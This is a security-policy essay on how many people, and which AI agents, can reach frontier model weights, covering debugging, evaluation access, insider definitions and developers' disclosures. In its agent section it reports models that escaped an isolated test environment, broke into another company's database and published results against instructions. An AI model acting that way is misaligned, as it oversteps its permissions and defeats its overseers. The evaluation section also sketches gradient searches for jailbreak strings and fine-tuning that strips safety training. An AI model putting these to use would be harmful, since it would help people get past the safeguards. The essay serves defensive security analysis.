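Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory, can require a closer look at the values. For example, a simple 4-bit method might divide a block of four weights (0.31, −0.70, 0.12 and 0.08) by 0.1 and round the results to 3, −7, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 0.1 again gives 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, close to the originals. But if one weight in the block were 7.0, the method would have to divide by 1.0 instead, and most of the others would round to zero. An engineer may therefore want to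 see where the unusually large weights are, and perhaps a few hundred of their values. The quantised file must stay on the server because it contains the whole model and its smaller size makes it easier to steal.

Training a frontier model also requires code that divides the weights among thousands of chips and keeps the chips synchronized. Engineers can write and test much of this code with random weights, because moving a number between chips takes the same time whatever its value. But the finished code handles all the real weights, so an engineer who could change it alone could make it send the weights elsewhere. At SL3, RAND would require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. An engineer could then steal the weights this way only if a colleague approved the change, though the same number of engineers would still work on the code.

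Merging checkpoints is easier to do without seeing the weights. An engineer might average two versions of a model, or permanently merge a LoRA adapter into its base model. The engineer chooses the versions and their proportions, and code does the arithmetic. The tool in Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* can process the file one piece at a time and quantise part of the result. It writes a complete model to the user's disk, which is harmless only because the base model is public. A developer with a secret model would need the tool to write to protected storage instead and give the engineer only the new model's name.

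Pretraining engineers seem to have the strongest claim to direct access, since their training runs continually save copies of the model. A run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would create 2,160 checkpoints. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, each checkpoint would contain 1 TB of weights. If the run used the Adam optimizer, each checkpoint would also contain two running averages for every weight, which take up another 4 TB at four bytes per value.

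The training program needs permission to write checkpoint files, but the engineer doesn't need permission to read them. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains that a Tinker customer saves a checkpoint under a name and later resumes training by giving that name. A developer's engineers could restart a pretraining run the same way. RAND requires approval for new copies, and no run could wait for that every hour. But RAND allows one approval to cover a set number of copies, so a developer could approve a run's checkpoints in advance.

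This arrangement fails if the engineer can run any program under the training program's account, because her program could then read the checkpoints too. Many research teams probably work that way, since it makes experiments quick to start. To remove direct access, a developer would have to restrict the account to reviewed code and block its outside connections. A few engineers might still need temporary access when a run breaks and they can't find the cause in the logs.

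### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers can avoid some of these restrictions by trying ideas on small proxy models first. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a model 100 times smaller, trained on 100 times less text, needs about 10,000 times less compute. If the proxy is too weak to be dangerous, a developer can let researchers keep it on ordinary servers and read its weights freely.

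Some results from proxy models carry over well. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* says that the best learning rate for LoRA is typically about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and that this factor holds across model sizes. A researcher could use such a rule to choose settings for a large model without trying dozens of values on it. Proxies are also useful for finding ordinary programming mistakes.

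Other results change with size. Suppose method A gives a loss of 2.00 in a model with a billion weights, and the loss falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase in size. Method B's loss starts at 2.05 but falls by 0.13 each time. Method A is still better at ten billion weights, but method B is slightly better at 100 billion. Researchers can look for such trends by training proxies of several sizes, though small differences are easy to misread. *LoRA Without Regret* found that, in a model with a billion weights, high-rank LoRA beat full fine-tuning on one set of examples and lost on another, possibly by chance.

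Proxies can also be too weak for the experiment. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how each one compares with the average. If every attempt fails, the model has no differences to learn from. With 32 attempts, a large model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 3% chance of failing every one, while a proxy that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 97% chance. Even with full access to the proxy's weights, a researcher would learn almost nothing from it about the training method.

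A proxy may also need protection. Its weights could reveal the developer's newest training methods, and a proxy trained on a larger model's answers might pick up some of the larger model's dangerous abilities.

Engineers can sometimes use a large public model instead of the secret one for work that depends on model size. Kimi K2, which Tinker supports, has about a trillion weights, enough to test much of the code for quantisation or for dividing a model among chips. But a public model will not reproduce problems caused by the developer's own architecture or data, so some tests must still run on the secret model.

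## Whether evaluation and debugging need the raw weights

Evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and most need only the model's answers. Engineers who debug try to find out why a training run or a service for customers has gone wrong. They sometimes have to look at the numbers inside the model, and may have to do so at night.

### Tests that use only prompts

To test whether a model can break into a computer network, evaluators give it a practice network and watch what it does. They often use a version without refusal training, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. The developer can offer this version through the usual prompt interface, so evaluators don't need direct access to the weights. But anyone who can prompt a model that never refuses can get dangerous help from it without stealing anything. A developer should therefore keep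 a short list of people allowed to prompt this version, separate from its list of people who can read the weights.

Test results are small compared with a model's weights. Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each. At four characters per token, that is about 200 MB of text, or 0.02% of the size of a 1 TB model. RAND gives two example limits on exports, 1 GB a month and 400 KB an hour. The transcripts would use a fifth of the monthly quota, but would take three weeks to export at the hourly limit. No one would read them all, since that would take one person about 2,500 hours. If software on the server graded them and returned 100 bytes per transcript, the scores would total 1 MB and take two and a half hours to export at the same hourly limit. A sample of 100 full transcripts would take another five hours.

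Some tests produce much more data. An AI agent can work on one task for hours, and 1,000 transcripts of a million tokens each would take up 4 GB. If the server returned a probability for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every step of the first test, the results would fill 10 TB, ten times the size of the model. Returning only the five most likely tokens would cut this to about 1.5 GB.

An evaluator who only sends prompts can avoid these quotas at SL3, but at SL4 she would share the output limit with everyone else.

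### What researchers used in 2023

Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) examines how much access to models safety researchers need. It draws on 66 papers, most of them by AI companies or citing those companies' work, and on interviews with 12 researchers. Of the 15 papers on evaluation, five used models only through an API, five used models that the researchers' own organisation had built, two used public models and three used a mixture. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone.

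An interview study concluded that prompting a model was enough for many evaluations at the time, though preferably with some fine-tuning. Interviewees wanted several things unrelated to reading weights, such as knowing exactly which model they were testing and being able to use old versions after a new release. One author tried to explain a model's behaviour by its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

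Counting published papers probably understates how much access evaluators need. Seven of the 12 interviewees said the access they could get largely determined which projects they took on, so the sample was less likely to include methods that required more access. Researchers also expected that prompts might not be enough to evaluate later models, whose possible bad behaviour would be more varied. But Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can probe a model, or switch off part of it, without seeing the exact values inside it, so an evaluator who needs more than prompts may still not need to read the weights.

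### When answers are not enough

Testing a model with prompts can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of similar prompts. A service that receives ten million such prompts a day could still have up to 3,000 failures daily. The tests also provide little evidence about how the model handles different kinds of prompts, and a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

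Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send prompts and read the answers. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had little more than that at the time.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model does not normally show. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard chemistry problems, but 60% after training on 50 worked examples. Fifty examples are unlikely to teach that much chemistry, so the model probably had most of the ability already. Evaluators can fine-tune a model through training functions like those that companies already sell, and the new weights can stay on the server. Fine-tuning also shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples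 almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

An evaluator can also use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Suppose she wants a 20-token string that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change one token in the string. The gradient for the input estimates how much each change would help, so her code can try the few hundred most promising, keep the best and repeat. RAND's forward and backward functions return this gradient. Ranking the changes also requires the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. This table is a small part of the weights (1.6 GB at a width of 8,192), so the ranking should run on the server, and only the finished string has to leave it. Without any of this access, she could develop the string on a public model and try it on the secret one. This worked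 against GPT-4 and Claude 2, but it may miss weaknesses that only the secret model has.

Reading a model's internal states could provide evidence that it lacks a certain behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, she can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but with activations she can train a classifier to detect which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This inference depends on the quality of the classifiers, and Casper's team acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.

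| Test | What the evaluator needs | What has to leave the server |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions or carrying out tasks | Prompts | Transcripts or scores |
| Trying to get past the safeguards by hand | Prompts to the version that customers use, with its filters | Transcripts |
| Measuring abilities without refusals | Prompts to a version without refusal training | Transcripts or scores |
| Training the model to reveal hidden abilities | Training functions | Scores before and after |
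| Searching automatically for prompts that defeat safeguards | Gradients for the input | The prompts found |
| Provoking failures by altering internal states | Permission to change activations | Transcripts |
| Checking internal states for signs of deception | Activations | A score for each answer |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can query an AI system as often as they like, the results reflect how it behaves in practice, and using prompts avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with what Casper's team argued, since a rigorous audit may need more than the minimum, but it is still an open question which audits justify the extra access.

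### White-box access without the file

Security specialists call full access to a system's inner workings "white-box" access, which for an AI model suggests having the weights file. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this allows every test that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning, gradient attacks and interpretability work.

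Casper's team suggests several ways to arrange this. An auditor could work remotely through a research API. She could develop her tests on a mock model she can fully access, then submit the code to run on the real one. Or she could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. The team warns that withholding weights does not by itself make an API safe. Sharing a few weights may be harmless, while sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the rest. They consider how to design an API that is both flexible and secure an open research problem.

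More recently, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, tried to match each kind of access to its risks. It drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and Google supported the project. It describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from prompts alone to white-box access, which it defines as including the model's full weights, architecture and training data.

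Even at the highest level, they do not propose that evaluators take away a copy of the weights. To prevent theft, they recommend controls that include secure enclaves for work on the weights and environments from which nobody can export anything. An evaluator under those controls would have something like isolated-network access rather than direct access.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when someone can read a model's internals. They rate it as medium when someone can send prompts, since that person could train an imitation on the answers. They consider permission to change the internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone with it could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. Even so, counting only the people who can read the weights misses some of the risk. An evaluator who fine-tunes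 a model through a restricted interface could damage it even though she cannot steal it, so she should work on a separate version that never reaches customers.

Stricter security makes outside evaluation harder. At SL3, RAND would give no third-party service access to the weights. At SL4, it would never allow third parties access to the weights or the protected machines that hold them. This seems to exclude an outside evaluator from the secure room. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, developers should give independent evaluators access to model internals where appropriate.

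The evaluator can avoid this conflict by using the mock model. She writes and checks her code on a model with the same structure but worthless weights, and the developer's security staff review the code and run it on the real model. She never touches the protected machines, but she has to trust the developer to use the right model and return the true results. To help verify this, her code could record the model's answers to a few prompts she chooses, and she could compare them with answers from the public service. That would catch an accidental mix-up, but a developer determined to cheat could get around it. The process is also slow if she wants to change her test after each result.

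### Four faults and what engineers inspect

Debugging is less predictable than evaluation because the engineer doesn't know in advance what she will need to see. She usually starts with logs and summaries. If they don't explain the fault, she looks at individual values, such as weights, activations or gradients.

| Fault | What the engineer inspects first | What she may need next | Can software summarise it in a secured environment? |
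|---|---|---|---|
| The loss jumps during training | Loss, gradient size and statistics for each layer | The training text, or a few tensor values | Almost always |
| A checkpoint is corrupted | File sizes and checksums | Counts of invalid values in each tensor | Yes |
| The model behaves differently in training and in service | The largest difference at each layer | Individual tensor values | Usually, but some cases need a closer look |
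| A machine or chip fails | Error logs, temperatures and test calculations | A memory dump | Usually, and the dump itself should stay inside |

The entries are based on how each fault arises rather than on a count of what engineers opened in past incidents. A developer could get that count from its own records.

#### A loss spike

The loss normally falls slowly. Suppose it has been near 1.9 for days and jumps to 3.5 within a few steps. The cause might be strange text in the training data, a learning rate that is too high or a faulty chip. One useful clue is the overall size of the gradients,

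‖*g*‖ = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>²)

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for weight *i*. In a model with 500 billion weights, this formula turns 500 billion gradients into one number, which reveals almost nothing about any particular weight.

Similar statistics for each layer help the engineer find where the trouble began. If the program records 20 of them for each of 100 layers, at four bytes each, it produces 8 KB per step. The thousand steps around the spike come to 8 MB, which would take 20 hours to export at 400 KB an hour. A 100 KB chart drawn on the server would take 15 minutes and might show that activations in one layer started growing 200 steps before the loss did. The engineer can then restart from an earlier checkpoint by name and skip the suspect text, all without opening the checkpoint.

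#### A corrupted checkpoint

A full disk or a broken connection can damage a checkpoint while the program is saving it. To detect this, the program calculates a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the data change, for each piece of the file. When it loads the file, it calculates the checksums again and compares them with the originals. For a 5 TB checkpoint in 5,000 pieces, with 32 bytes per checksum, the list takes up only 160 KB. The engineer can see which pieces are damaged and replace them from a backup.

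Checksums don't help if the numbers were already wrong when the program saved them. A calculation that overflowed, for example, may have filled a tensor with values that are not valid numbers. Code on the server can count these and report which tensors contain them.

#### A mismatch between training and serving

Developers often train a model with one program and serve it to customers with a faster one. The two can give slightly different results even with the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. One common 16-bit format cannot store 257 and rounds it to 256. A program that starts at 256 and adds 1 twice therefore gets 256, while one that adds the two 1s together first gets 258.

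An engineer has to distinguish these harmless differences from a mistake, such as a table with its rows and columns swapped. She can run the same prompt through both programs and ask for the largest difference at each layer. If the first 30 layers agree closely and layer 31 doesn't, she can test each operation in layer 31 separately. The mistake will often appear with random weights too. If it does, she can do the rest of the work on an ordinary computer.

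The difficult cases depend on the trained values. A few unusually large weights might overflow in one program but not the other, and random weights would not reproduce this. The engineer may want to see the largest values in a tensor, or a block of 64 numbers from each program side by side. Of the four examples, this is the strongest case of debugging that needs real weight values, but it needs hundreds of them rather than billions. A server that limits output would suit her better than a fixed set of approved functions, which might not include the comparison she needs.

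#### A hardware fault

Large training runs use so many chips that failures are routine. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run with 16,000 chips would lose about nine a day. No developer could wait for several people to approve access to the weights after each failure, but they don't have to, because software can stop the run, switch to a spare chip and reload the last checkpoint while an engineer reads the error code and orders a repair.

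A chip that produces wrong results without reporting an error is harder to find. Engineers can run the same calculation on several chips and look for the one whose result differs. The inputs can be random numbers, so this test doesn't need the weights either.

### Why a memory dump is dangerous

When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of the program's memory. Engineers use this memory dump to reconstruct what the program was doing. If the program was running a model, the memory also held weights.

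If a developer spreads a 1 TB model over 16 chips to serve customers, a full dump of one chip's memory would contain about 62.5 GB of weights. RAND's example limit for SL4 would allow only 50 GB out in a year. Dumps from all 16 chips would contain the entire model. The computer's main memory may also hold weights on their way to or from a disk, along with customers' prompts and the keys that decrypt the weights file. A crash-reporting tool that automatically attaches dumps to a bug report could therefore give part of the model to everyone who can open the report, even if they don't have permission to read the weights.

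Engineers rarely need the whole memory dump to debug a crash. A list of the functions running at the moment of the crash takes up a few kilobytes and is often enough to find the faulty line of code. The developer can store the dump on a protected server and extract this list automatically, leaving out the areas of memory that contain weights. If the list isn't enough, an engineer can open the dump in a sealed room. Confidential computing that met RAND's conditions would be stricter, because nobody could get a dump at all.

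### Emergency access

These rules are harder to follow when a fault is urgent, because waiting is expensive. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, each idle hour costs $40,000. At SL3, RAND requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it happens, and acknowledges that this may cause a significant delay. At SL4, any change to the code that connects people to the weights has to wait for a period such as 24 hours. Leaving the run idle for that long would cost the developer almost $1 million.

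The 24-hour wait gives several people time to notice a malicious change. Without it, an attacker who had taken over a few employees' accounts could propose a change and approve it overnight. An emergency exception would be just as useful to that attacker, who could crash the service and then request urgent access to repair it. RAND therefore insists that nobody be able to bypass the requirement for a second approver on security-related code, for instance with a button that forces a change through.

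A developer can still speed up access while keeping the second approver. An engineer on duty could request it, and a security officer and a manager from another team could both approve it. RAND recommends having qualified security staff on call at all hours from SL2 upwards, so someone should be available to respond. The permission could expire automatically after four hours, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators' credentials. The engineer would work in a sealed room or on a server with limited output. A log that neither she nor the approvers could edit would record why she needed access, every command she ran and everything that left the server. Someone who had not approved the request would review the log the next day.

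If a developer had two such emergencies a month, someone would have emergency access for about eight hours out of 730, or 1% of the time. As with any temporary access, a patient recruiter could still wait for an engineer's turn, so limits on what the engineer can take out matter as well as the time limit.

Sometimes a fault will have no approved fix, or the right approver will be unreachable. At SL4, RAND wants the developer to consistently put security before speed and flexibility, and to let the security team veto even commercially important changes. The same rules apply at SL5. Under them, a customer service with such a fault stays down until the proper people approve a repair. Customers would lose access for some hours, but the developer could not undo the theft of a model. A developer can shorten the outage by keeping the last working version of its serving program approved and ready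 to run, so that engineers can restore the service before they look for the cause.

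## Who is left out of the count: infrastructure staff, cloud partners and AI agents

Researchers, evaluators and debugging engineers want access to a model's weights so they can study them. Other people can reach the weights because they maintain the computers, write the software that protects the file, or work in the data center. Spies might try to recruit these people first, but a developer that counted only its researchers would leave them out.

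### Staff who run the machines

Cluster administrators manage the thousands of linked computers that train and run models. They create accounts, set permissions and repair faults, and on many systems they can open any file or give themselves permission to. Serving engineers maintain the programs that run models for customers. These programs must load the weights into memory, so an engineer who can change a program may be able to copy the weights even if her own account cannot open the weight files.

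The engineers who maintain a restricted interface are another group with some control over the weights. The interface hides the weight values from researchers only while its code works as the security team intended, and these engineers can change that code. If a developer moves 300 researchers onto an interface that 15 engineers maintain, the number of people who could take the weights without help falls to about 15.

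The count also leaves out the people who hold encryption keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long and fits on a scrap of paper, so limiting how much data can leave a building does not protect it. But the key is useless without a copy of the encrypted file, so a developer can give the key and the file to different people, and neither can steal the model alone.

Data-centre staff install servers and replace broken parts. They can do little with an encrypted disk, but a machine running the model is a better target. Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, lists stolen keys, physical access to servers and suppliers' access to critical systems among the ways to attack model weights.

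### What a second approver adds

RAND covered some of these people under a category it called "sensitive interactions", which is broader than permission to read the weights. Someone who changes the code that protects the weights may never open them, but can endanger them as much as someone who does. RAND's SL3 rules on advance review and second approvers therefore apply to both.

The benefit of the two-person rule depends on how carefully the second person reviews the change. Suppose 80 engineers can change the interface's code, and each has the 0.1% yearly chance of compromise used in earlier illustrations. The chance that at least one of them is compromised in a year is 7.7%. If a theft needs two compromised engineers, and their risks are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. But an honest colleague may approve a malicious change without noticing what it does. If reviewers miss one such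 change in five, the chance of a theft by one compromised engineer acting alone is still about 1.5% a year. Halving the share that reviewers miss would help about as much as halving the number of engineers.

Similarly, Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 list approval by several people and mandatory code review as ways to remove standing, high-privilege access to weights (Anthropic, 2026).

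### How Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much can depend on who counts as having access. The version that took effect in May 2025 included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which applied to models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Under this standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, or about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

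In a footnote, Anthropic distinguished insider risks by access to systems that process model weights. It promised robust controls against "basic insider risk," which came from insiders who had neither persistent nor time-limited access to those systems. It excluded from the standard "sophisticated insider risk," which came from insiders who had persistent access or could request time-limited access.

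"Sophisticated" therefore described a person's access, not their skill. A new graduate who could request an afternoon's access counted as a sophisticated insider, even though a gifted hacker in the marketing department counted as a basic one. The standard did not cover the employees whose numbers RAND's experts argued about.

Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion in the month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes that model's protections. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It added that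 the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

The comparison with jailbreaks may be right, but the point about the small number of employees is weak. The number of possible thieves affects the chance of a leak, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterwards. One thief can make the weights available to everyone by publishing them, as happened with Meta's Llama.

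### The argument over cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

Habryka started from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. Because Claude was available in so many cloud regions, he inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered a theft, an espionage team there would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He did not count these companies' staff as "insiders", so he thought Anthropic had promised to stop them.

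Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else. A second Anthropic employee said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. To support a broad reading of "insider threat", this employee cited the definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The employee also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft.

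Habryka answered that a broad reading would greatly enlarge the group that Anthropic did not promise to stop. He guessed it would contain 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought the definition mostly covered people inside Anthropic. Habryka replied that authorisation was irrelevant, since a thief is willing to do unauthorised things.

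### What the policy text supports

The text supports Habryka's reading of who counted as an insider. Anthropic attached its footnote to the words "internal employees". It also required itself to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would make little sense if the partner's staff were exempt. The March 2025 version covered suppliers and Anthropic's workforce under separate headings, and put the insider-risk programme under the workforce heading.

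The reply about authorised access does not match Anthropic's footnote, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights" and does not mention authorisation. The second employee admitted reading authorisation into the footnote and could not find out why Anthropic had worded it differently.

The narrower reading also undermines the claim that the scenario was out of scope. If only authorised people are sophisticated insiders, a data-centre manager without authorisation is an ordinary attacker and the standard covers her, so Anthropic has to show that she could not get the weights. The employee guessed that getting them would be quite difficult for her but was not confident, and Clinton said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

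None of this proves a breach. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic said that its chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy would settle any unintentional ambiguity in it. This rule let Anthropic choose the interpretation by which outsiders would judge its compliance, and presumably still applied after the May update, which changed little besides the footnote.

The dispute also shows why a developer should not define "insider" and set its security targets in the same sentence. A longer list of insiders usually means more people to guard against, but under Anthropic's footnote, moving someone from "basic" to "sophisticated" meant that the standard no longer had to protect against them.

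### People who can touch the machines

Physical access to servers makes theft much easier for some people than for others. Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that its own operators cannot log in and read customers' data. This protects well against a single dishonest technician, but less well against a company that has decided to take its own machines apart. Thiergart and colleagues noted in March 2026 that commercial confidential-computing products are still not designed to stop physical attacks.

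Habryka's scenario requires an executive to order the theft and get around the usual supervision. Most of his 2,000 to 3,000 people could do nothing alone, so their number is a poor measure of the danger he describes, which comes from three companies that could each act as a whole. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, that is about the same risk as adding 60 people to the access list. Both percentages are guesses, but they suggest that a developer should assess a cloud partner as an organisation instead of adding its technicians to a headcount.

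### What later versions of the policy say

Anthropic dropped the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version does not restore it. Anthropic's recommendation about malicious employees also covers "other insiders with maximal levels of access", which implies that "insiders" now includes more than employees. Anthropic mentions contractors and AI systems, but not the staff of cloud companies.

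The rewrite removed the disputed wording. Anthropic promised in February to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it did not say whether people with access to the weights were still outside their scope. The recommendation about insiders with maximal access would cover them, but it is not a commitment and applies only to more capable models.

In its new policy, Anthropic also says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime might one day cover its cloud partners, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models as well as hosting Claude.

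### Three totals for one company

The imaginary developer below has 40 people on its list of approved readers. All the numbers are invented, and nobody belongs to two groups.

| What "access" means | Who counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the file | The 40 approved readers | 40 |
| Technical ability to obtain it | Those 40, plus 30 cluster administrators, 50 serving engineers and 80 people who can change the interface's code | 200 |
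| Technical ability or physical reach | Those 200, plus 1,300 data-centre staff at partner companies | 1,500 |

The company could report that 40 people have access and a critic could say 1,500, and both would be correct. If two people had to approve every change to the interface's code, none of those 80 engineers could act alone. The middle total would then fall from 200 to 120 and the last from 1,500 to 1,420, while the first would stay at 40.

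The second total is the most useful for assessing the risk of theft by a single employee, but it is also the hardest to determine. A developer can read the first total off its permission list, but to get the second it has to test what each account can actually do. William Saunders's claim about hundreds of OpenAI engineers concerned the second total.

To shorten the list of people approved to read the weights, a developer has to give researchers another way to do their experiments. Reducing the number of administrators who could take the weights requires redesigning the developer's computer systems, which has little to do with researchers' needs.

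### AI agents that work with employees' permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the mistakes. Developers now use agents for much of their own work. An agent that runs under an employee's account can generally open whatever she can, so if she has direct access to the weights, her agents may too. Running 50 agents instead of one would not change the developer's headcount.

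Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. This figure does not show how many could access model weights, which could be zero or several thousand, because it counts an agent that corrects a web page the same as one that restarts a training run. The total also depends on the period measured. If each agent ran for an hour and was then replaced, the platform would run 720,000 agents in a day.

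Part of this work may involve systems close to the weights. In their guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to sensitive systems, including training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. They expect agents that automate AI research to need extensive access to a company's code and computing power, but do not say how many agents have which permissions.

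Even if the number of AI agents were known, it would be hard to compare with a number of employees. Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so whatever misleads one may mislead the rest, whereas one engineer's dishonesty is little evidence that another is dishonest. For this kind of risk, a thousand copies are closer to one insider doing a great deal of work than to a thousand separate insiders. Agents can also work through the night and read far faster than a human researcher.

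Agents can also widen access for people. Suppose an agent has permission to read the weights and 2,000 employees are allowed to instruct it. Even if none of them is an approved reader, each can ask the agent to do something with the weights. If the agent instead has only the permissions of whoever is instructing it, most of those employees gain no additional access. A developer should therefore count the people who can start or instruct an agent that has access to weights, which would be more informative than counting the agents running.

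Developers have said little in public about what their AI agents are allowed to access. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic describes a future risk from AI systems that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and could sabotage the company's work. It recommends compartmentalisation, restrictions, code review and monitoring, but does not say which agents can currently access the weights. Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to treat theft of the weights by a model as an insider threat.

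Permissions are an unreliable guide to what an agent can reach, as they are for an engineer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models without their usual guardrails left an isolated test environment and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model published its test results online despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew that model and later returned it to internal use with what one of its researchers called improved safeguards. Transformer does not report that any agent took weights in either incident.

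Better reporting might not produce a count of agents either. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many insiders have access at each level. Their summary of what to report covers AI systems' uses and permissions, but not how many systems have access at each level.

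## What developers have disclosed and what rules require

No frontier developer appears to have published how many of its staff can read its model weights. The available figures are outsiders' estimates, such as Nevo's "hundreds" and Oliver Habryka's guesses about Anthropic. The only firm upper limit is a company's total headcount. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in late 2023, when Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting the file containing the weights. At most about 300 employees could therefore have had access at that time. Anthropic has grown a great deal since, so its headcount no longer narrows the range much.

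Anthropic does publish counts for other kinds of sensitive access. In its February 2026 risk report, it disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block help with biological weapons. A few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting government users with security clearances. All of them could only send prompts.

Publishing only the number of staff with access to model weights would probably help a spy very little, since a spy trying to recruit one of them needs names. A large number might embarrass the company. The number could also mislead people unless the company explained whom it had counted, since the imaginary developer in the previous section could truthfully report 40, 200 or 1,500.

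Developers have mostly published policies, which set out what they intend to do, and descriptions of the controls they say they already have. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, compared several developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In every policy, the developer commits to protecting model weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous. Descriptions of existing controls are rarer, and outsiders have checked very few of them.

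### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers have been the most candid about how many people have access to model weights, though they give no figure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that training a large language model takes many teams, "which results in many people with access to the model weights".

Shah and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. They would apply this to buildings and computing clusters as well as to software. They also mention a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to each part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it. The team looks for access it could remove and for odd behaviour, such as early signs that an outsider is manipulating an employee. This is weak evidence about how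 Google protects any particular model. Although it sounds like a description of what Google already does, it comes from a paper about how developers should approach safety, and Shah and colleagues call that paper exploratory.

The paper also says that a developer should limit the number of people who can access the weights "unilaterally", meaning without anyone else's help. This is a better target than the number of people with any access at all, since requiring a second approver makes theft harder. To do this, it says, developers need interfaces that support standard machine-learning work, which security teams can then harden. This suggests Google did not yet have such interfaces for everything its researchers did in 2025.

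Shah and colleagues would protect a model at every stage of training, but they think attackers are most likely to target the weights after the final stage. A developer might therefore give many more people access to early checkpoints than to the final weights. A developer that published a headcount would need to specify which weights it covered.

They also say that confidential computing could in principle protect the weights throughout training, but they consider it easier to introduce when a finished model is answering prompts. Using it for training would require bigger changes to the infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to train and debug models.

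### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten that protect the weights of its more capable models. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and cloud settings stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. People with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour.

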